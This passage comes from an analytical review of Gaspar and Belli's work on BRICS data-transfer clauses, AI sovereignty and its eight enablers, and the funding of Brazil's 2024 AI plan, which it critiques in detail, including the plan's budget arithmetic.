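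The clauses are still a reasonable tool for commercial risks. Most misuse of personal data has nothing to do with intelligence agencies, and a customer whose address leaks through carelessness would benefit from a deadline for reporting the leak and a company to sue. But the authors overstate the clauses' effect when they say that the text ensures an appropriate level of protection throughout BRICS.

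### Reception by BRICS governments

The chapter also calls for a BRICS working group on data governance, with regular meetings of the national regulators, which had no official forum of their own when it was written. The principles and clauses were presented at an online event on 20 May 2025. According to FGV's *Webinar Data Governance in the BRICS* (2025), Belli introduced the event with Carolina van der Weid of Brazil's foreign ministry, and Iagê Miola, a director of the ANPD, gave the opening remarks. Speakers from Russia, India, Hong Kong and South Africa followed. The programme doesn't list Gaspar or describe the foreign ministry as an organiser.

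The next day, BRICS trade ministers meeting in Brasília approved the Data Economy Governance Understanding, which covers the same subject. BRICS (2025) promises to help establish a "mutually recognized and trusted framework" for transfers, subject to national laws. The members support compatible rules but recognise localisation as important for legitimate public policy. They agreed to hold an annual session on the data economy, and each year's presidency may set up temporary task forces to write action plans.

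This is broadly close to what Gaspar and Belli wanted, but the document doesn't mention model clauses. The webinar can hardly have shaped the text, which ministers approved a day later. Brazil's government had been working on the subject for months. CyberBRICS's *BRICS promotes webinar on data economy in the digital economy community* describes an official event that the trade and foreign ministries had organised for 18 March. According to BRICS, Vice-President Geraldo Alckmin said that Brazil's presidency had proposed the understanding.

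The officials also had their own reasons. In BRICS's *Digital Economy*, Ambassador Philip Fox-Drummond Gough of the foreign ministry points to differing national rules and 116 free trade agreements with commitments on data flows, and calls this fragmentation a challenge for developing countries. At their Kazan summit in October 2024, BRICS leaders had already called for a global data governance framework. The CTS researchers had been arguing for compatible rules since 2020, so they may have influenced the general direction, but nothing in the 2025 text can be traced to the chapter.

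The understanding creates no binding transfer rules. One of its task forces could still produce model clauses, but it is unclear whether India, which took over the presidency for 2026, has set up any.

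## AI sovereignty and Brazil's AI plan

In April 2023, CTS hosted a Latin American school on data governance, where participants proposed a new group at the United Nations Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting on internet policy that makes no binding decisions. According to the IGF's *Dynamic Coalition on Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance (DC-DAIG)*, they agreed that no suitable venue existed for discussing data and AI policy together, especially from the viewpoint of the Global South.

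Belli chairs the coalition with Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN special rapporteur on the right to privacy. Its members include an official of Brazil's data protection authority, the consumer institute Idec, and staff of Meta and Lenovo. Gaspar is not listed among its officers, but he and Belli edited the coalition's first two reports.

The first report has three versions. Belli and Gaspar (2023) presented a preliminary text, *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability*, for comment at the forum's Kyoto meeting in October 2023. The revised pre-print (Belli and Gaspar, 2025) has 24 chapters. The third version is the Springer hardback (Belli and Gaspar, 2026), which a bookseller dated 3 January 2026. Gaspar wrote the opening chapter with Belli, but its framework is Belli's own, from a 2023 essay.

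### The meaning of AI sovereignty

Belli's essay defined AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, muster and develop AI systems" while keeping control over them. The revised volume describes it as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate those systems. Belli and Gaspar define data sovereignty, one component of AI sovereignty, in similar terms.

Belli and Gaspar write in the opening chapter that Belli coined the term, and they complain that companies then took it over. They cite web pages on which, in their reading, the chip designer Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle tell governments that they can become sovereign by buying the companies' products. Belli and Gaspar call this naive, because a purchase that ties a government to one foreign supplier makes it more dependent. The criticism is fair, but Nvidia dates its own programme for national AI to 2019, so the underlying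 idea may not have come from Belli. The criticism is also awkward for Brazil, because its planned supercomputer will almost certainly run on imported processors.

### The eight enablers

Belli lists eight "key AI sovereignty enablers" and describes them as layers of one stack, in which a weak layer undermines the others. He applies them to Brazil in a chapter credited to him alone.

Belli starts with data, which developers need to train models. Brazil has a modern data protection law and a good open data policy, but he finds enforcement timid and notes that a few foreign platforms collect most of the personal data. He then turns to algorithmic models. A country that can write or adapt its own software can fit it to its language and laws. Belli praises Lula's first government for promoting free software from 2003 and regrets that Michel Temer's government reversed the policy in 2016.

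Computing capacity means the chips, servers and data centres that train and run models. Three American companies hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud market. Belli adds that access to a cloud is not enough if the provider ignores national law, citing two American companies that offered education platforms in Brazil without mentioning how they complied with the LGPD.

Meaningful connectivity is internet access that is reliable, fast and affordable. Belli worries about zero rating, in which Brazilian mobile plans exempt a few sponsored apps from their data limits. This practice makes it hard for a Brazilian start-up to reach users or gather data comparable to what the dominant social networks hold.

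Electricity is Brazil's strongest point because, according to Belli, renewable sources meet 70% to 80% of its needs. But he is puzzled that the government wants to expand the Santos Dumont supercomputer in Petrópolis, a small city far from both the power sources and the machine's likely users. The location probably matters less than he suggests, since Brazil has a national grid and researchers can use a supercomputer remotely.

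The other enablers are a digitally literate population, cybersecurity, and rules on AI risks. Belli criticizes digital education policy for concentrating on schoolchildren, although their parents never had such lessons either. He repeats the CTS call for a national cybersecurity law and agency. He warns that an AI law with flexible clauses will achieve little unless someone specifies what the clauses require. He also describes the data protection authority as so short of resources that it looks "ineffective by design".

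Belli and Gaspar call all eight enablers equally important, but they set no minimum for any and don't explain whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Two analysts who agree on every fact about Brazil could therefore disagree about whether it has AI sovereignty. The framework works better as a checklist for finding gaps, which is largely how Gaspar and two colleagues used it.

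### The budget of the Brazilian AI plan

Brazil's science ministry published the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), which runs to 2028, on 30 July 2024. The ministry's 2021 strategy, which Gaspar and Yasmin Curzi had criticised, set no deadlines or measurable targets, whereas the new plan assigned funding to most of its actions.

*Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024* (Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar, 2024) examines whether that money would support AI sovereignty. It applies Belli's framework but does not test whether the framework is a good one. Unusually for Gaspar's joint work, the article states who did what. Gaspar shared in the conception, method, first draft and revisions, while Johansson Neto collected the data. All three worked on Belli's CyberBRICS project, and Belli introduced the journal section in which the article appeared, according to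 CyberBRICS's *New AJIC Special Thematic Section*.

The plan contains 31 quick actions worth about R$350 million and 54 structural actions worth about R$22.5 billion (US$3.9 billion). The paper covers only the structural actions, which are meant to last longer. It matches each one to the enabler most directly related to its core objectives, then adds up the money.

| Enabler | Actions counted | R$ billion | Share |
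|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | AI models and applications, applied research | 11.3 | 46% |
| Data | Shared repositories, data management | 4.8 | 20% |
| Computing capacity | Servers, storage, chips | 4.8 | 20% |
| Education | Training, research networks, keeping talent | 2.8 | 11% |
| Electricity | Renewable supply, batteries, efficient cooling | 0.5 | 2% |
| Cybersecurity | Institutions and skills | 0.185 | 1% |
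| Connectivity | None found | 0 | 0% |
| Regulation | None found | 0 | 0% |

Johansson Neto and colleagues consider the small sum for electricity understandable, because Brazil already produces more power than it uses. They are more worried about cybersecurity and question whether R$185 million can protect everything else the plan would build.

Their paper's title asks whether the plan enables AI sovereignty, and their answer is roughly that it does in part. They think the plan could eventually make Brazil less reliant on foreign systems, but they doubt that spending on algorithms alone would do this, since most of the money would go to established industries that also need computing power, connectivity and security.

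### The largest allocation

The biggest item is the R$9.1 billion that the plan assigns to AI projects in industry through two programmes of BNDES, the national development bank. The plan aims to fund at least 500 projects by 2028, or about R$18 million each. The study counts the whole sum under algorithms because that category covers building AI solutions, including innovation projects.

This one decision accounts for about 80% of the category. Without the item, algorithms would receive R$2.2 billion of the remaining R$15.3 billion, or 14%, and fall from first place to fourth, behind data, computing and education. If a steelmaker used its share to buy servers, train staff and rent an American model that spots defects, the method would count all of that as spending on algorithms, though none of it would produce a Brazilian algorithm. BNDES is also mainly a lender, so companies may have to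 repay much of the money, unlike a direct payment for a public supercomputer.

The arithmetic is also inconsistent, because the six categories add up to R$24.4 billion, not R$22.5 billion. The published percentages match the higher figure. If the total were R$22.5 billion, algorithms would receive 50%.

The second-largest action, R$2.3 billion for data centres that run on renewable energy, is hard to find in the results. The paper lists smaller items as the largest in both data and computing, and the action is more than four times the electricity total. Counting it under electricity would raise that enabler's share from 2% to about 11%. The data are available on request, so another researcher could probably resolve this. The more useful finding, that no structural action was mainly about connectivity or regulation, doesn't depend on these sums.

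### Planned and actual spending

A budget shows a government's priorities within a particular plan, but not whether a project worked, who owns the result or how much of the money went to foreign suppliers. Johansson Neto and colleagues acknowledge that the enablers differ in cost and that Brazil starts from a stronger position in some than in others. Writing a law costs far less than building a supercomputer, so the zero for regulation is weak evidence of neglect. Congress was already considering an AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024. Other programmes may also fund what this plan leaves out.

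It is unclear how much of the R$22.5 billion the government has spent since 2024, or on which actions. A November 2024 news report said the Santos Dumont upgrade had begun, but that doesn't show that the full R$1.8 billion allotted to it has been spent. In September 2025, *Soberania Digital e Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Belli, Medon et al., 2025) still referred to the plan's investments as proposed.

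Gaspar is third of five authors on that discussion paper, which is harsher about the connectivity gap than the 2024 article. They argue that the investments in algorithms and computing will be relatively useless to citizens while 78% of the population lacks meaningful connectivity. Full internet access costs close to 15% of a minimum wage by their estimate, while the sponsored social networks already offer their own AI at no extra charge.

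That is a serious problem for any Brazilian chatbot meant to attract the public. It matters less for AI in a hospital or a factory, which can benefit people who have no data plan.

The authors argue that India's ban on zero rating let local start-ups compete on equal terms. The ban may have helped, but mobile data also became very cheap after the operator Reliance Jio entered the market in 2016, and that probably helped start-ups that needed customers at least as much.

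### A national system for digital sovereignty

The discussion paper apparently grew into a book with the same main title, which Lumen Juris published in 2026. Belli, Gaspar and six colleagues (2026) signed the book as a whole, not by chapter, so individual chapters can't be attributed to Gaspar. Luciana Santos, the minister whose department wrote the AI plan, introduced the book, and Esther Dweck, another minister, wrote the preface.

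The book expands Belli's list to nine enablers by adding "cognitive-informational resilience", which concerns a society's vulnerability to manipulation. It also widens the electricity enabler to cover minerals. The larger change is to propose a new national council on digital sovereignty, a technical secretariat to support it, a fund, and an assessment of technological autonomy.

The book emphasises public procurement, with examples from the United States, China and Austria. Belli argued in his earlier chapter that Brazilian software policy did too little to create demand. A subsidised start-up still needs customers, and the state can be a large one. But a preference for national suppliers can leave a public office with a more expensive or worse product. A new council would have to work alongside existing bodies, such as the interministerial committee on digital transformation, which the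 book also considers for the council's role.

### AI risks in Gaspar's chapters

Gaspar describes the risks of AI most clearly in the coalition's second report, *AI from the Global Majority*. FGV finished its edition (Belli and Gaspar, 2024) in November 2024, in time for that year's forum. The Springer edition (Belli and Gaspar, 2026) came out as an e-book in April 2026, according to a bookseller. Both editions have the same 25 chapters, and CyberBRICS counts case studies from 16 countries in them (*Pre-print AI From the Global Majority*). The contents list posted by CyberBRICS credits Gaspar with only the opening chapter, again with Belli.

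The "global majority" means the populations of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Belli and Gaspar argue that most of these regions share a history of colonial exploitation and now depend on technology that others design. They warn that governments use AI surveillance to suppress dissent, and that facial recognition is often less accurate for people of colour and can lead to wrongful arrests. Biased systems can also deny people jobs, loans or fair treatment in court.

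Their economic concerns include the loss of low-skilled jobs and software that manages gig workers for efficiency at the expense of their well-being. They add that models trained mostly on English may serve other speakers badly, and that data centres can strain local energy supplies. In the opening chapter of *The Quest*, they also discuss faster and larger cyberattacks and argue that regulating risks is necessary but not sufficient. These are mostly harms from systems already in use, and the chapters' discussion of risk does not cover people losing control of advanced AI. The coalition has since taken up safety more directly. In *New book*, Belli reminded members that its 2026 call for papers was on AI safety and security.

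The 2024 chapter introduces other people's essays, so it gives few figures or cases of its own and proposes broad remedies, such as retraining workers, using more diverse data and building efficient systems. The warning about data centres also applies to those Brazil plans to build, although renewable power would reduce their emissions.

### Cost, duplication and state control

The most obvious objection to AI sovereignty is its cost. Belli cites an estimate that China allotted about US$291 billion to semiconductor projects in 2021 and 2022, roughly 75 times the structural budget of the PBIA. He accepts that many countries may never build the full stack and calls it an ideal to work towards.

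He proposes using open software, since a government can adapt an open model without paying to train one from scratch. This is a good proposal, and it is better now than when he suggested models such as BLOOM and Falcon, because newer open models are far more capable. A country that relies on open models still depends on others to train new ones, but nobody can easily take away the copies it already has.

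Sovereignty could also lead dozens of governments to pay for the same work. Belli and Gaspar reply that they do not want "AI autarchy", or national self-sufficiency. They think a sovereign country understands the systems it uses and trades with as many partners as possible on fair terms. Belli also suggests that neighbouring countries adopt common data rules so developers can use more data.

The Brazilian plan puts little money into that kind of cooperation. It sets aside R$50 million for sharing research infrastructure with other countries, compared with R$1.8 billion for a supercomputer that the government wants to rank among the world's five most powerful. It also allots R$1.1 billion to Portuguese datasets and a Brazilian language model. Johansson Neto and colleagues justify the model by saying that global ones may not meet the country's linguistic and cultural needs. They don't test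 this claim, and the leading commercial models already write fluent Brazilian Portuguese. Control is a stronger reason, because Brazil could inspect its own model and keep it running if a foreign supplier withdrew.

The last objection is that sovereignty gives governments an excuse to control people. Belli concedes that the idea has been "flirting with authoritarianism and protectionism". Belli and colleagues trace the official debate to a 2011 proposal from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which China and Russia lead. They answer the objection with the example of Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant payment system. Before Pix, they say, people could make instant electronic payments at any hour only through Visa and Mastercard, which charged 3% to 5% per transaction.

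The definition of AI sovereignty, like that of data sovereignty, sets no democratic conditions, although Pix shows that a state can build popular digital infrastructure without becoming authoritarian. The missing conditions matter more because by 2025, according to CyberBRICS, Belli was calling AI sovereignty a "prerogative" of states as well as a capacity.

In his chapter of *The Quest*, Divij Joshi, a lawyer and doctoral researcher at University College London, asks whether talk of sovereignty can accommodate concerns about injustice and democratic participation. He notes that five providers had over 98% of India's broadband subscribers in March 2023, and Reliance Jio alone had about 439 million. A country can therefore stop depending on foreign companies but leave its people dependent on a domestic one. Belli and Gaspar mention Joshi's criticism in their introduction. Their account of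 computing capacity calls for rules against concentration, but they don't extend the point to connectivity, where Joshi's figures show concentration.
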